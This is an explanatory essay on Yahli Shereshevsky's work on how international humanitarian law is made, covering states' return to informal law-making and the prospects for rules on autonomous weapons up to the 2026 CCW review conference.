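# Yahli Shereshevsky on how international humanitarian law adapts to autonomous weapons

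## Who is Yahli Shereshevsky, and how is the law of war made?

Yahli Shereshevsky is an international lawyer and senior lecturer (associate professor) at the University of Haifa. He wrote his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Yuval Shany, who has since become a co-author. He works on international humanitarian law, law-making, legal theory, military technology and international criminal law. In most of his writing, he asks who shapes the law of war when states cannot agree on treaties.

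Shereshevsky's *Back in the Game* (2019) examines how states returned to shaping the law of war by informal means, and his *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* (2021) examines the legal treatment of soldiers with enhanced bodies. His article *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022) covers autonomous weapons, among other technologies. In *State-Academic Lawmaking*, Hughes and Shereshevsky (2023) describe how governments benefit from journal articles that look independent but are written by scholars with close government ties. His chapter *Applying the law of armed conflict in domestic courts* (2024) is about judges who know little international law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against weapons that attack without meaningful human control, even if those weapons follow the law better than soldiers do.

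### The rules and the compromise behind them

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how belligerents fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. A different body of law governs whether a state had a right to go to war. IHL applies equally to aggressor and victim.

The rules of war are a compromise between humanitarian concern and military necessity, meaning an army's need to use the force that will defeat its enemy. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, and an attack may be lawful even if the attacker knows it will kill civilians. But a commander may not bomb a town to frighten its inhabitants, however much that would shorten the war. According to a University of Michigan profile, Shereshevsky's dissertation examined how wars between very unequal sides strain this "pragmatic compromise".

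Three rules govern most decisions to attack:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the military ones.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must take the feasible steps, such as checking the target or choosing a smaller bomb, that would spare civilians.

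All three set outer limits. Shany and Shereshevsky stress that the law permits force against a legitimate target but does not require it, so a commander may decide not to fire.

The rules also leave a good deal open to interpretation. They provide no formula for weighing a destroyed ammunition store against the lives of the family next door, and two conscientious officers can disagree about what counts as "excessive". Much therefore depends on whose interpretation other people accept.

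### Where the law comes from

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It sets out detailed rules for protecting civilians, and its Article 35 forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

Customary law is unwritten. It forms from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never joined a treaty containing the same rule. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, for example. But according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2025 Symposium* (2025), the Israeli authorities accepted in a 2025 case about aid to Gaza that the "core" of the Protocol's Article 70, on relief for civilians, reflects customary law. The parties therefore agreed on the rule's status but disagreed about what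 it required.

A common practice among states becomes customary law only if states believe that the law requires or permits it. This belief is called *opinio juris*, and states show it by what they say or do. Practices that armies share only out of convenience create no law. Governments therefore have a reason to state their legal views publicly. The United States refused to ratify Additional Protocol I, but in 1987 its officials presented a selection of the Protocol's principles that Washington was willing to support. They left out the provisions on wars of national liberation and the ban on reprisals against civilians. The selection was meant to help some rules become customary law and to prevent others from doing so.

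Soft law consists of non-binding texts that still influence how states and courts understand their duties. Norway and Argentina led the process that produced one such text, the Safe Schools Declaration. States that endorse it make a political commitment to protect education during armed conflict but take on no new treaty obligation.

Shereshevsky usually prefers a wider term, informal law-making. Hughes and Shereshevsky define it as any non-binding output "that intends to shape international law", whoever produces it. This includes UN General Assembly resolutions, experts' manuals, reports by campaign groups and some legal scholarship. The broad definition lets them compare a foreign ministry with a professor, who may be competing to shape the same rule. But intentions are hard to prove, and the definition covers texts that everyone ignored as well as those that changed how armies behave.

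### How a reading becomes a rule

Non-binding texts matter more when treaties are vague, because an interpreter can then add a duty without changing the treaty's text. Shereshevsky gives a good example in his contribution to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, a series of posts on who develops the law of armed conflict.

In its 2006 Targeted Killings judgment, the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the killing of members of Palestinian armed groups. Traditionally, proportionality in the law of war weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, without counting the life of the targeted fighter. The court borrowed another notion of proportionality from constitutional law, which requires a government to choose the least harmful means that will achieve its aim. It read that duty into the law of war, although no state had negotiated such a rule.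 Soldiers now had to consider arresting a fighter before killing him, if they could make the arrest without undue risk.

Three years later the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and publishes influential studies of it, issued guidance on when people who take part in fighting lose their protection. Its position was nearly the same as the court's. Forces may target members of armed groups at any time, but must use the least harmful means. Shereshevsky suggests that one could see the guidance as a translation of the judgment into proper law-of-war terms. This comparison doesn't establish that the ICRC took the idea from the court. The guidance, too, was criticized.

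Almost nobody in the field accepted another part of the same judgment. The Geneva Conventions contain one article on wars between states and another on conflicts "not of an international character", and different rules follow from each. Without mentioning either article, Chief Justice Aharon Barak classified the fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups as international because it crossed the state's borders. The US Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about a conflict with a non-state group in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. It relied on an incomplete quotation from an ICRC commentary and cited the wrong page number, which it had taken from a brief submitted to the court.

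Shereshevsky attributes both episodes to judges' limited knowledge of the field. He still thinks their general experience can lead them to a sensible result through faulty reasoning, as it did on the least harmful means. The two halves of the Israeli judgment also illustrate that an interpretation remains one court's opinion unless others accept it. The court had the same authority in both, but only one of its interpretations gained support outside Israel.

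### Why the general treaties stopped

From 1864 until 1977, governments revised IHL mainly at large diplomatic conferences, for which the ICRC did much of the research and drafting. The conference of 1974–1977 produced two Additional Protocols, one on international and one on internal conflicts. States' only addition to the core of the law since then is a minor 2005 protocol that created a new protective emblem, the red crystal.

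In *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*, Shereshevsky considers new treaties on military technology very unlikely, largely because states possess that technology unequally and so have different interests. A state that has no drones of a certain kind loses nothing if they are banned, and may be safer, while a state with a large fleet of them gives up an advantage. By contrast, any army can want a rule that captors must feed their prisoners, because its own soldiers may be captured. He sees a similar difficulty in reaching agreement in wars between states and armed groups, where a government with an air force has little reason to agree on the law of targeting with fighters hidden in a city.

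The history of the Protocols complicates this account, since very unequal parties did negotiate them. Decolonisation had filled the conference with new states, each with one vote. African and Asian governments, with liberation movements attending, got the law on international wars extended to struggles against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes. They also secured prisoner-of-war protection for captured "freedom fighters". Western governments saw these changes as political and some of the new combat rules as unrealistic. France did not join Additional Protocol I until 2001, and the United States has never ratified it.

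Inequality between states did not prevent a treaty in 1977, but it led to one that the strongest military power rejected. Afterwards, powerful states became less willing to return to a conference they might lose when they had other ways to influence the law. Hughes and Shereshevsky add the more mundane reason that informal texts are quicker to negotiate, easier to revise, and don't need ratification by a parliament at home. States would have these reasons to prefer informal texts even if they were equally powerful.

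### Treaties on single weapons

States did go on making treaties about particular weapons. Four matter here.

| Weapon | Treaty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 13 October 1995 |
| Anti-personnel mines | Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | 18 September 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 30 May 2008 |
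| Nuclear weapons | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 7 July 2017 |

Bans on named weapons leave less room for dispute than the general prohibition on unnecessary suffering. The legal scholar David Turns found very few cases in which the general prohibition affected states' views on whether a weapon was lawful.

These four treaties only partly refute the claim that unequal states cannot agree, because willing states can write a treaty without the states that have the most to give up. Some historians of the law hold that states tend to ban weapons of limited military value, and medieval attempts to outlaw the crossbow failed because it was so effective. Many states did give up mines and cluster munitions, which are useful to armies. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the one on nuclear weapons.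 The laser ban is the only one of the four that all three powers have joined, and it dealt with a weapon that no army yet relied on.

### Autonomous weapons and the CCW

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of a drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies a target with its own software and fires a missile at it. People designed the drone and decided to send it there, but nobody chose that target. The usual term in diplomatic papers is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while opponents usually say "killer robots".

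International law has no formal definition of autonomous weapons, and the wording of one would determine which existing weapons a new rule covers. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* quotes a definition from the US Congressional Research Service, which describes systems that use sensors and algorithms to identify a target independently and destroy it "without manual human control". A weapon whose operator watches a screen and can call off the strike could meet this definition, because nobody is steering it by hand. Shany and Shereshevsky use the phrase "without further human intervention", and whether the same weapon fits that description depends on whether supervision counts as intervention.

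States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its protocols set the actual limits, each for one type of weapon. States can add new protocols, as they did for blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons.

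The CCW works by consensus, so it adopts a text only if no participating state objects. No vote is needed, and a lukewarm government can let a text through by staying silent. But a single opposed government can block a text that every other state supports, even if that government is developing the weapon under discussion. This rule also means that any protocol the CCW adopts starts with the acceptance of the states whose arsenals it affects. The laser ban passed under this rule. A total ban on anti-personnel mines could not, so its supporters took it to a separate negotiation where opposed states had no veto.

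## Why does he say states came back to making humanitarian law?

In the 2000s, the most influential new texts on how IHL applies to wars with armed groups came from the ICRC, courts, UN experts and campaign groups. The governments fighting those wars published little legal reasoning. In *State Opinio Juris and International Humanitarian Law Pluralism*, Schmitt and Watts (2015) warned that states were losing influence over the law by staying quiet. Michael Schmitt taught at the US Naval War College, and Sean Watts was a law professor who also taught at West Point. They held that only states "make" IHL, and that "the guns of State IHL opinio juris have fallen silent". They said others were filling the gap, including scholars who presented new ideas as settled law. Schmitt and Watts accepted that states often had good reasons to keep quiet but thought they underestimated the consequences.

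Shereshevsky (2019), in *Back in the Game*, agrees with much of this as a description of the early 2000s. But he argues that the United States and Israel had already started speaking again by the time Schmitt and Watts published. He also thinks Schmitt and Watts looked too narrowly, almost entirely at the United States and only at opinio juris. Governments had legal positions in those years but didn't volunteer a detailed public defence of them. Outsiders could piece the positions together from court briefs, leaked memos and reports to UN committees.

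### The years of silence

In 2005 the ICRC published a two-volume study of the rules it considered customary in international and internal wars. The study mattered a great deal to the United States and Israel, neither of which was a party to Additional Protocol I. The Bush administration answered in 2007 with a twenty-page response that dealt mostly with method. Its lawyers objected that the ICRC had relied on the views of non-state actors to identify law that states make. (Shereshevsky uses "non-state actor" for any international actor other than a state, including the ICRC and international courts, but not for armed groups.) The administration did not publish its own account of which rules were customary.

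Israel engaged even less with international bodies. When the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered the legality of Israel's separation wall in 2004, the government addressed only whether the court should hear the case. It also refused to cooperate with the UN Human Rights Council's inquiries into Israel's wars.

Shereshevsky thinks the American and Israeli governments were relying on an old view of international law, in which state practice matters most and publications by others matter little. A powerful state that believes this has no reason to explain itself. Suspicion also played a part, since the Bush administration saw international law as a constraint on American power and Israel regarded many international institutions as politicised.

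Britain took a middle course. It published a military manual in 2004, shortly before the ICRC study, and one British lawyer reportedly described the timing as a way to "get in our retaliation in advance". But the drafters deliberately left out the most disputed questions, such as the status of armed groups' members. Charles Garraway, who worked on the manual, said states were generally reluctant to publish manuals because they feared others would use the manuals against them.

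### What the United States and Israel published

In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, gave a speech to the American Society of International Law defending the Obama administration's positions on detention, drones and targeted killing. Other officials followed with speeches and statements. In 2011, for example, the White House accepted that Article 75 of Additional Protocol I, which sets minimum guarantees such as a ban on torture, was customary law in international wars.

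Schmitt and Watts dismissed the speeches as "vague glimpses" of the American position. They thought the United States had not committed itself on which members of an armed group soldiers may attack at any time. Shereshevsky replies that US officials had said in several speeches that formal membership was enough. The ICRC's 2009 guidance allows such attacks only on members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting.

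The Department of Defense took the same position in its Law of War Manual of 2015, a document of about 1,200 pages. The Department also denied that soldiers must use the least harmful means against a legitimate target, a duty that Israel's Supreme Court and the ICRC had endorsed. In December 2016, near the end of Obama's presidency, the White House issued a 66-page report on the legal framework for American military operations. The report contained few new positions, but gathered the speeches into one official document and cited the Manual repeatedly without reservation.

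Israel mostly published reports about particular events. After the Gaza war of 2008–2009, it again refused to cooperate with the Human Rights Council's inquiry, but this time it issued its own 164-page account before the inquiry reported. About 20 pages dealt with the law. Israel accused human rights groups of jumping from civilian deaths to allegations of war crimes, and said that not every rule in the ICRC study was customary.

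The two Turkel reports came from a commission of inquiry, with foreign observers, that Israel appointed after its soldiers boarded the *Mavi Marmara* on 31 May 2010. The ship was trying to break the naval blockade of Gaza, and nine passengers died. The first report covered the legality of the blockade and the boarding, among other questions. The second, in 2013, covered how a state must investigate alleged violations of IHL, and it drew on foreign experts' studies of six other countries.

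Shereshevsky considers the second report more important because its subject extended well beyond one incident. The International Criminal Court must leave a case to a state that is willing and able to investigate it properly. A government that helps define what counts as a proper investigation, and then meets that standard, has a better chance of keeping its soldiers from being prosecuted there.

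Israel's report on the 2014 Gaza war discussed the law in more detail than its 2009 report. It defended the use of artillery in cities and explicitly rejected the ICRC's "continuous combat function" test. It took a more cautious position on whether the fighting counted as an international war. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in the Targeted Killings case that such fighting did, and the ruling was binding in Israel, but most scholars disagreed. The report cited both views without choosing between them. Shereshevsky sees the influence of scholarship here, but he also gives a less flattering explanation. When he wrote, the International Criminal Court's statute listed 34 war crimes for international conflicts and only 19 for internal ones, so the scholars' classification would expose Israelis to fewer possible charges.

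### Why an unofficial text is hard to ignore

Shereshevsky explains the change with the example of a law clerk at the ICJ who has to say whether an article of Additional Protocol I is customary law. To answer from scratch, she would need to collect what dozens of states have done and said about it, probably over decades. She has other work and no strong view on the matter, and the ICRC study already offers an answer, so she starts there and often looks no further.

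Shereshevsky thinks many people who apply this law, including judges and military lawyers, want to get it right but lack either the specialist knowledge or a preference strong enough to justify months of research. Psychology may also influence them. The first answer a person reads can anchor later judgement, and a text that looks like the status quo puts the burden on anyone who wants to depart from it. People also tend to follow experts whom their colleagues respect.

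The clerk is imaginary, and Shereshevsky gives no figures for how often real clerks behave this way, but there are similar real cases. In *Hamdan*, the US Supreme Court copied a wrong page reference from a brief, which is fairly direct evidence that busy judges borrow from others' work. In Britain, the Court of Appeal relied on scholars' blog posts, over the government's objections, in a case about detention in Afghanistan.

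Some evidence counts against this. The legal scholar Steven Ratner studied how a European official used non-binding norms to persuade governments to protect national minorities. The norms worked best on people who knew little international law, while a small group of foreign ministry specialists kept insisting that they weren't binding. The people who argue about IHL are often specialists like these. Shereshevsky answers that even experts now know only a narrow part of the field. He adds that the ICRC presented its study as a description of binding law, which makes it harder to set aside than an openly non-binding declaration. I find the second reply stronger, because a specialist can easily recognise a non-binding declaration but has to do research to check whether a claimed customary rule is real.

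If he is right about the clerk, criticism alone will not displace a text like the ICRC's. Many scholars attacked the study's method, but it remained the standard reference because readers persuaded by the critics had no other text to consult. Governments that disliked its conclusions had to write one the clerk could use instead.

### When a state will act alone

Shereshevsky sets out five conditions under which he expects a state to invest in a legal text of its own:

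1. Non-state actors have produced texts on the issue, or the state expects them to.
2. The state has a significant interest in the issue.
3. Those texts conflict with the state's position.
4. No other influential non-state text competes with them, and the state doesn't expect one.
5. A treaty or a joint soft-law text would be so costly to negotiate that acting alone is more efficient.

The fifth condition extends an argument by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal about why states choose soft law. A treaty may influence behaviour more than a declaration does, but it also takes more bargaining, and states choose the declaration when the extra influence isn't worth the extra bargaining. Shereshevsky applies the same comparison to joint texts and texts that one government writes alone. A government that writes alone doesn't have to bargain with any other. Its text will probably have less influence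 than a joint one, but governments may be unable to agree on a joint text when the subject is bitterly disputed.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance is his best example, although a state didn't write it. The ICRC had planned to publish it with a group of experts, but many of them asked to remove their names. The ICRC then published it under its own name alone, and it still became the main reference on the subject.

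However, a state that acts alone can still face delays, and its government departments have to bargain with each other. In 2013, two critics complained that the Pentagon's manual was already 30 months late.

### Borrowed techniques

The new texts also looked different from older statements of a state's legal position. Shereshevsky argues that the United States and Israel were trying to persuade readers, as participants in a debate would, and borrowed their methods from the ICRC and other non-state actors. If they had only wanted to record their opinio juris, they could have published a page of short rules.

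States sent speakers to conferences and hosted their own. Koh, a well-known professor before he joined the government, opened his 2010 speech by reminding the audience of his earlier talks to the same society. Israel hosted a conference on the law of armed conflict in 2015, with more than 70 participants, and a larger one in 2017. It took the guests on field trips to see the conditions its commanders faced. A law journal at Vanderbilt University published papers from the 2017 conference.

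States also wrote like academics. The first version of the Pentagon's manual had almost 7,000 footnotes. The Pentagon put it online for free, and one of its lawyers pointed out that anybody in the world could read it. Israel published its Gaza reports in English. The manual's drafters included an email address for comments and revised the text twice in 2016, once to change a section on journalists that had been heavily criticized. Shereshevsky thinks such openness may slightly weaken a text's authority, but that small concessions make the whole text look more legitimate.

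Hughes and Shereshevsky call techniques like these micro-processes of informal law-making. Shereshevsky's examples in *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* include two from cyber warfare. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a book of rules for cyber operations written by experts, presents its rules as existing law. In 2020, the Israeli government lawyer Roy Schöndorf set out his country's views on cyber operations in a speech. A US Naval War College journal published the speech as an article the next year, so scholars can now cite it as they would cite each other's work.

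### Help from like-minded lawyers

Some non-state actors sided with states. Among them were those Shereshevsky calls "LOAC lawyers", from "law of armed conflict", who start from military necessity and see the law as a way to reduce war's horrors at the margins. Many are serving or former military lawyers. The larger group, "humanitarian lawyers", starts from human dignity. LOAC lawyers noticed the silence of states early because it left them outnumbered, and they urged governments to speak up.

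Schmitt, one of the two scholars who had complained that states were silent, was helping to put their case. He advised the first Turkel commission. Israel then gave him and John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, unprecedented access to its military lawyers, and they published favourable articles on Israeli targeting shortly before the government's report on the 2014 war. Schmitt also led the experts who wrote both editions of the *Tallinn Manual*, under the auspices of a NATO-affiliated centre.

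Shereshevsky uses the *Tallinn Manual* to explain an awkward exception to his account. Cyber warfare met most of his conditions, since the law was vague, the stakes were high and a treaty was unlikely, yet by 2019 the United States had said little about how IHL applied to it and Israel almost nothing. He argues that they didn't need to say more. On membership in armed groups, the manual's experts recorded both the American view and the ICRC's, and put the American one first. Most also thought that human rights law did not cover a state's electronic spying abroad unless the state physically controlled the territory or the person. A state that can accept such a text gains more by leaving it alone than by issuing its own, because the manual looks more neutral than a defence ministry's document would.

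This argument is clever but hard to test. Shereshevsky suggests that US officials avoided relying on the *Tallinn Manual* partly to make it look independent, but if they had cited it approvingly, he could have counted that as cooperation too. A study by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany of eleven cyber incidents found limited support in state practice for some of the manual's key rules. Shereshevsky replies that the states involved did not criticize those rules either. But states didn't stay silent for long, even though the manual was favorable to them. France published its views on IHL and cyber operations in 2019, and Schöndorf gave his speech the following year. Perhaps both governments wanted to correct points in the manual, which would fit the third condition.

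In a later article, Hughes and Shereshevsky look at a closer form of cooperation, which they call "state-academic lawmaking". A scholar with strong ties to a government consults its officials informally, then publishes an article in a leading journal as independent work. The collaboration is somewhere between secret and public. The government then relies heavily on the article in its diplomacy and eventually acts on it. The state has formal authority but looks self-interested, so it benefits from the scholar's apparent impartiality, and the scholar, who can't make law, benefits from the state's authority.

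One of their cases is a 2012 article by Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, on when a state may use force against an armed group abroad before the group attacks. Bethlehem wrote that his principles were not "the settled view of any State" but that he drew on detailed discussions with several states' legal advisers. British and Australian officials later endorsed his account of when an attack is imminent. Another case is Schmitt and Merriam's work on Israel. The third comes from China, where two institutions published long critiques in law journals of the 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea.

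The practice dates back at least to the early 1600s, when Hugo Grotius wrote his defence of free navigation at the request of the Dutch East India Company. It is hard to identify with confidence, because officials and scholars who share training and conferences often agree without any arrangement, and a half-hidden collaboration leaves little documentary evidence.

### How well does the argument hold up?

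*Back in the Game* bases its argument on the United States and Israel, which Shereshevsky chose because no other country's conduct in war attracts as much legal attention. He suggests that other states with similar views can let these two do the work and take the criticism. That is plausible, but it means that most governments would stay silent if his thesis were right, and they could also be silent for many other reasons. He also drew his five conditions from the events they are supposed to explain. The Chinese case suggests that other powerful states use related methods, though it concerns the law of the sea.

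The largest American document, the manual, is a doubtful statement of the country's position. Its preface says that the manual's views do not necessarily reflect those of the State Department, the Justice Department or "the US Government as a whole". Many lawyers concluded that it can't count as American opinio juris, and some suspected that the departments disagreed about its contents. Shereshevsky largely accepts the formal objection but thinks it matters less than it seems. People looking for the American position will open the manual anyway, as the clerk opens the ICRC study, and the White House cited it in 2016 without repeating the disclaimer. I think he is right about the manual's influence, but the manual is weaker evidence that the United States deliberately decided to return to law-making, because one department wrote it without committing the others.

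The American change could be explained more simply by Barack Obama replacing George W. Bush, since Obama's officials were friendlier to international law and under pressure at home to be more open about drones and detention. Shereshevsky replies that Israel changed course in the same years under right-wing governments that were no fonder of international law than their predecessors. He also points out that John Bellinger, Bush's own State Department lawyer, had begun defending the administration's detention policy in public in 2006. The Israeli comparison shows that a government can take up this kind of law-making without liking international law, but it doesn't show why the United States did so. Israel also had reasons of its own, such as the greater intensity of the Gaza wars and a power struggle between the government and the Supreme Court. The best evidence that Israel was responding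 to non-state actors is that it published each of its Gaza reports while a UN inquiry was under way, and the evidence for the United States is less direct.

Donald Trump's first term fits the argument less well. The five conditions seem to have held much as before, since the ICRC was still publishing, American interests had not shrunk and a new treaty was no easier to negotiate. Yet the administration engaged less with international law, and when it updated the 2016 White House report in 2018, it classified significant parts. In his conclusion, Shereshevsky says that states will not always use these tools when the conditions are met, and that the Trump administration was less likely to. He hoped the trend would pass, as Bush's approach had softened in his second term. The conditions therefore describe a state's incentives, and whether a government acts on them depends partly on its attitude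 to international law.

Shereshevsky does not claim that the states' effort worked. Nobody has measured how much the conferences, footnotes and friendly articles changed what judges and armies take the law to be. He argues that the first detailed text on a question has an advantage over later ones, which gives some reason to doubt the effort's success, because the ICRC published first on customary law.

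## How does he expect rules for autonomous weapons to be made, and has he been right?

In 2022, Shereshevsky expected law-making on new military technology to follow much the same pattern he had found in wars with armed groups. States would fail to agree on treaties, and governments, the ICRC, campaigners and scholars would compete to shape the law through informal texts. But in *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*, he warns that technology makes informal law-making harder, because nobody knows exactly how armies will use the new weapons and accurate information about them is hard to get.

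### Why he thought a treaty unlikely

Shereshevsky gives two main reasons to doubt that states will agree on a comprehensive treaty. The first is that autonomous weapons are useful to armies. A drone that chooses its own target can complete an attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and one soldier can launch many such drones. The second is that some states have far more of the technology than others.

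Shereshevsky draws on Sean Watts, one of the two scholars who had complained that states were silent, when he discusses usefulness. In a 2015 article, Watts compared weapons that tolerate regulation with weapons that resist it, and considered a weapon's effectiveness the main obstacle to regulating it. Armies used the crossbow despite fears that it would upset the social order.

These two reasons lead to different predictions. If the obstacle is that only some states have the weapons, a treaty should become easier to reach as cheap drones spread and more states have to fear them. But the spread of drones won't help if the obstacle is that the weapons are effective, because every army will then have an effective weapon to give up.

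### What uncertainty and secrecy change

The main governments knew what they wanted in the disputes over wars with armed groups, but their interests are less clear with new technology. A government considering limits on autonomous weapons has to guess whether it will be ahead or behind in ten years. Even a country that is ahead can't be sure it benefits, since an army that depends on software gives its enemies software to attack. Shereshevsky cites the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who calls this the "capability/vulnerability paradox".

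States therefore hesitate to take legal positions they may regret. In theory, uncertainty could make agreement easier, because a government that doesn't know whether a rule will help or hurt it has a reason to choose a fair one. But governments can also wait, and meanwhile they spend money on the weapons, train soldiers to use them and become less willing to give them up. For this reason, Shereshevsky thinks acting early is better from a humanitarian perspective. The early ban on blinding lasers fits this view.

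Secrecy makes early action difficult. An outsider who wants to know whether a weapon can distinguish a soldier from a farmer needs test results that armies don't publish. Even after an attack, investigators may be unable to tell from a drone's wreckage whether its operator or its software chose the target. Secrecy hinders customary law as well as treaties, because other states can't accept or protest against a practice they can't see.

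These conditions make flexible informal texts more attractive, because states can revise them as they learn more. In 2019, the CCW states produced such a text, a list of eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they left open how much control a human must have.

### Fear of technology

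Early action also has a risk, because people know least about a technology when it is new and may judge it by films and instinct. Shereshevsky warns that fear may lead to bans on future weapons that might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because its own survival doesn't matter. He also warns that enthusiasm may lead armies to trust weapons that work worse in a crowded city than in a test.

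As evidence of the fear, he cites a 2020 Human Rights Watch survey of governments' positions. Most states emphasised the dangers of autonomous weapons, and only a minority discussed possible benefits. He concedes that a comprehensive survey of the literature would be very hard to do. The Human Rights Watch survey is weak evidence of bias because, as his own account of unequal interests implies, states without advanced weapons have good reason to stress the dangers, and because Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban.

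His later work with Yuval Shany puts less weight on this worry and opposes even weapons that comply with the law if they lack meaningful human control. Because the law never requires an attack, a machine that attacked every lawful target it found could comply with the law and still kill people a soldier would have spared. The 2022 warning still matters, because a rule that keeps humans in control may save some enemy soldiers but lead to some civilian deaths, and nobody has the data to compare the numbers.

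### Old rules for new weapons

Shereshevsky thinks that far-reaching interpretations of existing law can often serve in place of new rules. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argues that the existing rules of war usually work for new technologies. If she is right, lawyers can usually interpret an old rule to cover a new weapon, and a bold enough interpretation may change the law as much as a treaty would.

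Take the duty of precautions as an illustration. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A lawyer who wanted to find a duty of human control in this article could argue as follows:

1. The duty falls on the people who plan or decide upon the attack, so they can't hand it over to a machine.
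2. A commander who sends a drone to hunt over a wide area for many hours doesn't know what it will attack, and so can't verify the target.
3. The commander must therefore limit the area, the time and the kinds of target until she can foresee what the weapon will hit.
4. Somebody must also watch the weapon and be able to stop it, or nobody could cancel the attack when the target turns out to be civilian.

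A critic would reply that the article requires verification but doesn't require a person to look at the target. Commanders already rely on radar and other sensors. If software recognised tanks more reliably than officers do, the duty of precautions might require an army to use it. The fourth step is the weakest, because many missiles can't be recalled in their last seconds and lawyers don't think this makes them unlawful. The third step withstands the criticism better, because even if the machine does the verifying, the commander needs good grounds to trust it in the place where she sends it.

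States would still have to accept this interpretation, and the Pentagon rejected a similar one that would require using the least harmful means. The United States and Israel haven't joined the Protocol, so the argument would have to hold for the customary rule on precautions too.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, accepts Eichensehr's general point but thinks it doesn't fully cover autonomous weapons. She says they require states to "explicitly revise rules or create entirely new ones". To stretch old rules to a new weapon, lawyers need to compare it with something familiar, and Crootof argues that every available comparison is misleading. Unlike an ordinary weapon, an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, and unlike a soldier, it can't be put on trial. She also finds comparisons with child soldiers and animals used in war misleading.

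Crootof's work on accountability gives an example. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so an autonomous weapon could destroy a hospital without anyone having committed a crime, if its designers, commander and operator had all acted with reasonable care. She proposes "war torts", under which the state would owe compensation whether or not any individual was guilty. A court could hardly create such a system by interpreting the duty of precautions.

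In May 2021 the ICRC also called on states to adopt new, binding limits on autonomous weapons. It wanted to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. For all others it proposed human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use. Much of this resembles the third and fourth steps above, so an interpreter might derive similar limits from existing law without a treaty. The ban on targeting people is different, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets and the duty to verify a target doesn't protect a soldier whom the machine has identified correctly.

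### What happened in the treaty talks

Shereshevsky's article appeared in June 2022, six months after a CCW review conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Another failure was therefore fairly easy to predict, though not everyone expected one. The political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote in January 2022 that the collapse had cleared "a better path" to a treaty, since supporters could now pursue one outside the CCW.

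They mostly stayed. In 2023 the CCW states told their expert group to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group finished in September 2026. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. A week earlier, the ICRC (2026) had published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain.

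The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but they had not yet started to negotiate one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they begin. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

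The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which also wants a treaty, and some of what he reports about Russia's motives is corridor talk. But he recorded how the proposed mandate changed from day to day:

| Time | Proposed mandate, as Løvold reports it |
|---|---|
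| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
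| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States adopted the last version. They aim to finish the talks by 2028, and any state can still stop the result from becoming a binding protocol. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepts that it could also be viewed less favourably. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. The social-media headline of The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel as an opponent. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

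### How well the forecast has held up

As of December 2026, states have made no treaty on autonomous weapons, so Shereshevsky's forecast has been right so far. Two of the leading military powers also did the most to weaken the mandate, as he would expect of states with an advantage to protect.

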